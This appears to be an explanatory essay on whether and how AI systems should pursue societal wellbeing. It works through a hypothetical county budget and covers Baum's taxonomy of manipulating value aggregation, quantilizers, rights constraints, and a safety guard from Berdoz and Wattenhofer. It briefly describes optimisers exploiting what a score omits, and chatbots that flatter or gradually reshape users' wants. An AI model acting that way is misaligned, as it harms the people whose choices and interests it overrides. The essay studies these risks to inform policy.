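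After the workshop, the charity Turn2us sent participants a document headed "You said, we did", which set out how their comments had changed the report. Reporting back like this makes it harder to ignore people quietly, but gives them no power to insist on changes. The council could go further and promise in advance to adopt any indicator that, say, two thirds of a panel supports, unless it is unlawful or costs more than a stated sum to collect. Such a promise is easier for a council to make than for a company, since residents can vote out councillors who break it.

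### Manipulating the answer

Once the public's answers bind the council, somebody has a reason to tamper with them. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, classifies types of tampering by whether they affect standing, measurement or aggregation, and by whether they happen while the process is being designed or while it is running. The table applies his scheme to the county.

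| | In the design | While it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | Invite only registered voters | Hold the meetings during the harvest |
| Measurement | Ask whether to "waste" money on halls | Spread false claims about who uses them |
| Aggregation | Draw district boundaries to suit one side | – |

The last cell is empty because Baum treats any change to the counting as a change to the design. District boundaries alone can reverse a result. Suppose 200 of 500 panel members want to close the halls, and the council counts the vote in five districts of 100. If three districts have 60 of these members each and the other two have 10 each, they win three of the five districts with 40% of the votes.

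Such a process is hard to judge from outside because most of these choices have a respectable defence. There are decent arguments for consulting registered voters and for consulting everyone who sleeps in the county. A designer can choose the option that gives the result he wants and then quote the argument for it. Baum compares this with the sham elections that authoritarian governments hold to look legitimate. He worries that people who praise public input without conditions make it easier for developers to do the same.

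Participants can also manipulate the result by misreporting what they want. Of the 100 people who ranked the chatbot's three answers about village halls, 55 preferred the order A, B, C and 45 preferred B, C, A. Under the Borda rule, with 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second, B wins with 145 points to A's 110. If the 55 pretend to like C better than B, A wins with 110 points, C gets 100 and B gets 90. If the other 45 expect this, they can put C first to stop A. Then C wins with 145, although all 100 people think C is worse than B. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that every voting rule for three or more options sometimes rewards this kind of lying, unless it leaves the decision to one person or to chance.

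Baum's gravest example concerns far more powerful systems that would follow the combined values of everyone alive. A government could get its way by killing the people who disagree. He imagines one country that builds such a system while another invests in weapons and attacks just before the machine combines people's values. Past killings already affect whose values would be counted. Indigenous peoples would make up a much larger share of the world's population if colonists hadn't killed so many of them, and their traditions tend to give more weight to nature and future generations. A system that counts only people alive today would give those traditions less influence because of the killings.

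Forbidding every attempt to influence people's values would be a mistake because it would rule out teaching and honest argument. Baum suggests three ways to tell good influence from bad. One is to ask whether the society's existing laws allow it. Another is to ask whether it improves the process of consulting the public, as the campaign for women's votes did by correcting whose views counted. The third is to apply an ethical theory that doesn't depend on what most people think. He argues that the third is indispensable. A dictatorship's laws may permit killing people to change the society's values, and the process could still consult everyone left alive.

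Defenders of public input can reply that the alternatives are open to manipulation too. If experts choose the goal, someone will try to influence which experts are appointed, and Baum accepts that a system built to maximise happiness could be gamed by altering people's capacity to feel it. The defenders are right, so the council has to compare safeguards, since every method needs them. Several are easy to adopt. The council can fix and publish the questions, the invitation list and the counting rule before anyone answers, and let an outside body draw the sample. Afterwards it can recount the answers under a few other reasonable rules. If plan B wins under all of them, the choice of rule did not decide the result.

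As a stronger safeguard, Baum suggests a hybrid system that mainly maximises people's total experienced wellbeing and follows the public's values when doing so barely lowers that total. This would stop the system from acting on a vote that made the county as a whole much worse off. It wouldn't have protected the travellers camping on county land, though, because cutting off their water raised the total by 100 points. To protect them, the council needs a rule that applies regardless of the vote or the total.

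## Should a machine maximise societal wellbeing at all?

A rule that keeps the travellers' water on whatever the total can stop the system from choosing the budget with the highest score. A council that adopts such a rule has stopped short of maximising wellbeing, and it ought to have a reason, because the argument for maximising is a serious one. It has three premises:

1. Wellbeing is what ultimately matters.
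2. The council can estimate it well enough.
3. A system without this goal will serve a worse one.

Much of this case appears in Layard and De Neve's textbook *Wellbeing*. In the chapter *What Subjective Wellbeing Is and Why It Matters*, they argue that every person and organisation should do what it can to produce the greatest overall wellbeing. The book's *Introduction and Summary* gives income per head as a historical example of a worse goal. Enlightenment thinkers judged a society by its people's happiness, but they could not measure it, so income per head replaced it as the goal.

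### Does anything besides wellbeing matter?

Almost everyone agrees that wellbeing matters. To justify maximising it, the council must also accept that nothing else matters in itself and that a bigger total is always better. The Gradient's *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing* accepts the first claim and treats democracy, education and fairness as valuable only because of how they affect people's experience of their lives.

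The philosopher W. D. Ross gave a counterexample in 1930. Suppose you can keep a promise and do 1,000 units of good, or break it and do 1,001 units of good for somebody else. Ross thought the extra unit wouldn't justify breaking the promise. The county faces the same choice if it has promised Nell's village a ramp and then learns that the money would do 0.1% more good in town. A welfarist can reply that broken promises damage trust, so building the ramp does more good once that damage is counted. That is usually right, but it makes the council's duty to Nell depend on whether anyone would notice the broken promise.

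Even someone who rejects Ross's view needn't want a machine that maximises wellbeing. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick accepted that people may produce more happiness by following other aims than by pursuing happiness directly. A council might produce more wellbeing with software that keeps promises and obeys fixed limits than with software that calculates the best action afresh each time. The first premise is about what makes an outcome good, and we can't infer from it which instructions will lead a fallible system to good outcomes. I take this to be the largest gap in the argument.

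### How good does the estimate have to be?

People's ratings of their own lives predict some of what they later do, so the council can estimate wellbeing at least roughly. Whether a rough estimate is good enough depends on how many budgets the system compares. Suppose all the budgets are equally good, and the estimate for each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the budget with the highest estimate will look about 0.6 points better than it is if the system compares two budgets, 2.5 points better if it compares 100, and nearly 4.9 points better if it compares a million.

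Chance errors like these lead only to disappointment, as with the lunch clubs. But errors also come from what the score omits, and a wide search favours budgets that raise the score at the expense of what it omits, as the omitted-attribute theorem predicts. An estimate that is accurate enough to compare two budgets that councillors wrote can therefore be much too inaccurate for choosing one from a million that nobody has read.

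### Who decides what is good for Nell?

Nell wants the road resurfaced. Suppose the council builds a hall instead, because the system forecasts that a hall would do more for her life satisfaction. This is *paternalism*, overriding someone's wishes for her own good. Scaltsas (2023), in *Reconceiving ‘Wellbeing’ in AI Governance*, argues that paternalism defeats its own purpose. On the Aristotelian view he describes, choosing what is good for oneself is part of wellbeing, so an AI that chooses for people can't guarantee them wellbeing.

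The Taxpayers Association of Europe makes a political version of this complaint in *End the "Happiness Legislation"* (2025), objecting that the EU increasingly replaces individual responsibility with preventive regulation. One of its targets is the proposed Digital Fairness Act, which is meant to prevent exploitation. The act is a weak example of paternalism, because a law can stop a company from exploiting its customers without overriding anything the customers want.

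The council could try to meet the objection by adding autonomy to the score. Martela and Ryan (2023) recommend that national accounts of wellbeing measure whether people's needs for autonomy, competence (being able to do things well) and relatedness (close ties to others) are satisfied. The score would then reflect whether people feel controlled. But the system could still overrule Nell whenever it forecast a large enough gain in something else, and she might reasonably say that it had no right to make the decision.

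A better reply from defenders of maximising is that refusing to choose a goal leaves some other goal in place. A social media feed has to put posts in some order, and if its designers don't choose that order to serve wellbeing, they will probably choose it to increase engagement. A budget system without a stated goal will probably cut costs. The Collective Intelligence Project's *We should all get to decide what to do about AI* describes the wider default, in which investors decide what technologists build, regulators handle the risks, and everyone assumes that the collective good will follow.

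This reply is convincing about feeds but less so about the county, where councillors could go on dividing the budget themselves. It also compares maximising wellbeing only with bad goals, when the council could aim at residents' capabilities instead. That would leave more decisions to Nell, such as how to spend her Tuesdays, though the council would still have to judge which opportunities are worth paying for.

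### Rights that no total can override

One rival to maximising limits what the system may do in pursuit of a higher score:

maximise W(b), choosing only from budgets *b* that violate nobody's rights

A limit of this kind differs from a very large weight. If the system counted the 50 travellers' losses ten times over, cutting off their water would count as a loss of 5,000 points instead of 500. The system would still cut it off if 5,001 residents each gained a point. If the travellers have a right to water, the system can't cut it off, however many residents dislike them.

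For Robert Nozick, rights restrict what each agent may do, so the council may not cut off one camp's water even to stop a mob from cutting off the water of two. If the council instead minimised the total number of rights violations, it would still be optimising a total, just as it would if it maximised wellbeing.

Absolute limits are hard to apply to risk. A new road might raise each resident's yearly chance of dying by one in a million, which for 50,000 residents means one expected death every 20 years. If the right to life forbids any added risk, the county can never build a road. If it forbids only risks above some threshold, somebody has to pick the threshold, and the benefits of roads will probably influence the choice.

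Rights can also determine which jobs to give to software. Open Rights Group's *AI and the Public Sector* (2026) sorts public-service tasks by how much they vary and by whether errors would interfere with human rights and, if so, whether the interference could be reversed. Under such a test, the council might let software schedule road repairs but not decide who loses their water supply.

Rights work better alongside a goal than in place of one, because plans A, B and C probably violate nobody's rights, and the system would still need some other way to choose between them.

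### Principles that people with different values could accept

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel argued that designers need principles that people who disagree about morality could all regard as fair, and don't need to discover the true morality. He considered three ways to find such principles: looking for values that different moral traditions already share, such as human rights; asking what people would choose if they didn't know their place in society; and combining people's views through voting or similar methods.

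The county's residents might agree that everyone should be able to reach a clinic within half an hour, that no village should lose more than a tenth of its funding in a year, and that the council should publish its reasons. The system would discard any budget that broke these rules, even if it had the highest total wellbeing. A devout villager and an atheist commuter could both accept these rules without agreeing about what makes a life go well.

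Asking people to ignore their own position doesn't settle which plan they should choose. Suppose a resident has an equal chance of being a commuter, a townsperson or a villager. Her expected wellbeing is 6.67 under plan A, 6.33 under B and 5 under C. Harsanyi thought she should choose the plan with the highest average, which is A. Rawls accepted the same thought experiment but thought she should protect herself against the worst position, which means choosing C, the plan with the lowest average.

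Gabriel and Geoff Keeling developed the approach in *A matter of principle?* (2025). They argue that systems should follow principles that come out of a fair process. Following the user's intentions, or being helpful, honest and harmless, isn't enough, because the people a system affects are also owed a justification. The 400 villagers beside the route-planning app's shortcut would then have a claim that the developer must answer, even if the app's users gained more than the villagers lost.

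A fair process takes time, and experience with public consultations suggests that its organisers will have a lot of influence over the result. It may also produce principles too vague to use in choosing a budget. But it gives the villagers a reason for losing that they could accept, which a total doesn't.

### Norms for a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, criticises the assumption that people's preferences adequately represent their values. Someone may prefer one budget to another because of fairness, gratitude or her commute, and the preference alone doesn't show which. Some values may also be impossible to put on one scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose that AI systems instead follow standards suited to their social roles, which the people concerned would negotiate.

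For the county, the machine's obvious role is budget officer. A good budget officer gives honest forecasts, says how uncertain they are, follows the law, and warns the council about harm it may have overlooked. She doesn't move money to the villages just because she privately thinks villagers' lives matter more. A chatbot that comforts residents would have different standards, including some about privacy that don't apply to road repairs.

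This explains much of what people expect from officials, and it doesn't require a complete theory of wellbeing. However, two excellent budget officers could recommend different plans. Existing roles can also be unfair, since a county officer's traditional duties might never have included consulting farm workers. And some software has no human counterpart. No officer has ever been able to compare a million budgets overnight, so there is no settled custom for doing so.

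### Aiming for good enough

The council could also tell the system to look for a plan that is good enough, an approach the economist Herbert Simon called *satisficing*. Suppose the council wants every group to score at least 4 and the total to be at least 18. Plan A fails because villagers score 2, and plan C fails because its total is 15, so the system recommends B. Nobody has to decide how many points for commuters are worth one point for villagers.

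That result depends on conveniently chosen numbers. If the council raises the minimum for each group to 5, no plan passes. If it lowers the minimum total to 15, both B and C pass, and the system needs another rule to choose between them. A budget can also meet every target and still do harm, because satisficing doesn't protect anything the targets omit.

In *Quantilizers* (2016), the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a way to limit that danger. The system might take 100 budgets that councillors could plausibly have written, rank them by score, and pick at random from the best ten. Suppose one of the 100 scores highest only because it does serious harm that the score leaves out. A maximiser will always choose it, whereas the random method will choose it one time in ten. In general, picking at random from the best share *q* of a list causes at most 1/*q* times the expected harm of picking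 at random from the whole list.

The protection depends on the quality of the list, and the council gives up some of the gain from finding the best budget. It would also have to explain to the residents of a village why a random draw decided their bus service. Still, it seems reasonable to give up the last few points of a score that nobody fully trusts.

### Advice without a decision

Many people would prefer that the system only advise. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, recommends that governments use AI to test the likely effects of policies while politicians keep making the decisions, according to The National's *AI must be at heart of intelligence operations, says Tony Blair* (2026). In December 2026, King Charles and several AI companies unveiled ten principles that also keep humans responsible for the most consequential decisions, according to Khaleej Times' *King Charles and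 tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026).

Advice can carry a hidden objective, though. The county can divide its £12 million between job training, clinics and village halls in 91 ways, using whole millions. If the system ranks these budgets by the score that leaves out trust, the top seven all spend nothing on halls. Councillors given only those seven could choose freely among them, but any choice would close every hall.

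The council can avoid this by writing its own budgets and asking the system to forecast each indicator separately. Councillors would then see the forecast for loneliness as well as for incomes, and could take into account things that nobody has measured. This also fits Eckersley's suggestion that a machine should hand doubtful comparisons to a person.

The drawback is that councillors will miss good budgets they never thought of. As Korinek and Balwit point out, delegation is useful because the agent can use its own knowledge and abilities, but that freedom causes problems when its goals differ from those of the person delegating. Councillors may also approve whatever the software puts first because they have forty other items on the agenda. They have time to examine one budget a year properly, but probably not thousands of small grants. For those grants, it may be more honest to use a tightly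 limited automatic rule than to have someone sign off on files they haven't read.

### Can an AI agent safely run a government?

Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, examine what it would take to go beyond advice. They picture society as moving between possible states, with each action changing the chances of what comes next. They score people's satisfaction in each state with a formula from the same family as the one with α. An agent is *aligned*, by their definition, if it always takes the actions that maximise

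expected value of W₁ + γW₂ + γ²W₃ + …

where W₁ is welfare after the first step and γ (gamma), a number below 1, makes later steps count for less. Since no one can do this exactly, they look for a *probably approximately aligned* policy, which comes within a chosen distance ε of the best possible result with a probability of at least 1 − δ.

The method they analyse uses a model of society to simulate the results of each action and asks a sample of people how satisfied they would be with them. It then looks further ahead by simulating what could follow, and picks the action with the highest estimate. They prove that such a policy exists if, for every state and action, the gap *D* between the model's probabilities and the true ones satisfies

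D < ε²(1 − γ)⁴ / (8 × R²)

*D* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and *R* is the difference between the highest and lowest possible values of the sum above.

Suppose residents score their satisfaction from 0 to 10, welfare is the average score, and each year counts 95% as much as the one before. Then *R* is 10 / 0.05 = 200. If the council accepts a result within 10 points of the best, *D* must be below about 0.000000002. For an event whose true chance is 50%, the model's estimate would have to be between 49.997% and 50.003%. Even with a perfect model and only three options, the formula requires over 30 billion simulated outcomes for each option at a single step, and people would have to rate them all. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, so a less accurate model might do well in practice, though the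 theorem wouldn't guarantee it.

Berdoz and Wattenhofer don't claim that anyone could govern this way, which they say would mean trying "to maximize a dubious approximation of social welfare". They offer a weaker guarantee that works with any decision-making software, including a language model. A guard estimates each action's value, allows a margin for error, and blocks the action unless some future policy could still bring welfare up to a chosen minimum. The software may still choose badly, but with high probability it won't put that minimum out of reach.

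The guard also works poorly when forecasts are poor. On the same scale, if the model puts the chance of even one event at 52.5% when it is really 50%, the margin grows as large as the whole range of possible welfare, and the guard blocks everything. Refusing to act is a reasonable precaution when the software proposes something new, but it is less useful in March, when the county must have a budget.

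Much of the result also depends on assumptions about satisfaction. People must be able to judge a complete description of society, so Nell would have to rate a county she has never lived in. The population and everyone's tastes must stay the same, which rules out births, newcomers, and people who lower their expectations after a hall closes. People's answers must be comparable in whatever way the chosen formula requires. A random sample must also represent everyone, which is why the theorem excludes maximin. If the council asks 1,000 of its 50,000 residents, it has a 98% chance of missing the worst-off resident.

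The argument depends most on its definition of alignment. Under that definition, information other than people's satisfaction can only break ties, so a right has no force unless it changes somebody's satisfaction score. With a simple average, an agent that cut off the travellers' water for a net gain of 100 points would count as aligned. The proof assumes that an agent should maximise satisfaction, and shows how accurately a model must predict satisfaction for the agent to come close to doing so.

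### Two policy proposals from 2026

Governments could also make wellbeing a goal of AI policy without asking any machine to maximise it. In *Optimising for happiness in EU technology policy*, which *Royal Society Open Science* accepted in August, Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2026) at the Oxford Internet Institute propose adding happiness to the goals of EU AI policy. According to the abstract, companies that want subsidies should have to predict measurable benefits for happiness, and policymakers should hold them to their predictions.

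The researchers count tax breaks, privileged access to land, water and data, and weaker regulation as subsidies, as well as cash. They focus on relatedness, competence and autonomy because decades of psychological research link these to happiness. In their summary for the Oxford Internet Institute, they give an example of a threat to each: chatbots that imitate empathy may displace real relationships, generative AI may erode students' skills, and flattering chatbots may undermine people's control over their own choices. In Computer Weekly's *The public deserves socially beneficial technology in return for its AI investment*, Wachter argues that GDP alone is not enough to measure what the public gets back.

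A company that wanted cheap water for a data centre in the county would have to say how its product would improve people's lives, which is more than most companies have to say now. The claim would be difficult to check. If life satisfaction has a standard deviation of 2 points, researchers would need about 25,000 people with the product and 25,000 without it, together the county's whole population, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 0.05 points. A rise that small would still be worth 500,000 WELLBYs a year across ten million users. Weakened regulations are also hard to tighten again for just one company that misses its target, because they usually apply to the whole industry.

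The charity Carnegie UK starts from a broader goal. Its report *Governing AI for Collective Wellbeing*, which the TRFT Library and Knowledge Service summarised in October 2026, urges governments across the UK to make collective wellbeing their main approach to governing AI. It focuses particularly on systems that public bodies use or govern, so it is directly relevant to the county's software, whereas the Oxford proposal would apply to the company that sells the software.

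Carnegie UK's *What is collective wellbeing?* defines collective wellbeing as everyone having what they need to live well now and in the future. It gives equal prominence to social, economic, environmental and democratic outcomes. Carnegie UK's *Putting wellbeing at the heart of decision-making part 2* recommends putting this into practice through a framework that begins with a vision of a better society, adds outcomes and indicators that suit the place, and connects them to government spending. The council would still have to choose how to weight the outcomes, because giving them equal prominence doesn't set their weights.

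Under the Oxford scheme, a company gets no credit for a benefit that nobody can measure and may face no penalty for harm that nobody measures. Measuring three psychological needs as well as GDP leaves less out, but a measure of autonomy can still miss manipulation. The Oxford researchers describe autonomy partly as the feeling that an action comes from oneself, and a chatbot that gradually changed what Nell wanted could leave that feeling intact. The researchers' support for fundamental rights matters here because the law can forbid manipulation whatever people report.

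Carnegie UK's framework allows for outcomes that its indicators capture badly. If residents report that their village is deteriorating even though its figures look fine, the council can act without first creating a new statistic. This flexibility also makes it easier for the council to explain away bad results. The Oxford scheme is stricter, but it gives companies a financial reason to choose predictions that are easy to meet.

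Carnegie UK also measures some of what the Oxford scheme leaves out. Its yearly index asks over 7,000 people 26 questions (Higman, 2025, *Life in the UK 2025*), some of them about democracy. In 2025, 72% of people said they couldn't influence decisions affecting the UK as a whole (Milne, 2026, *Closing the distance between the state and the public*). That question treats having a say as part of a good society. But the answers record whether people feel they have influence. A council could improve the answers by holding friendly meetings that change nothing, so it would also need to publish which decisions residents had changed.
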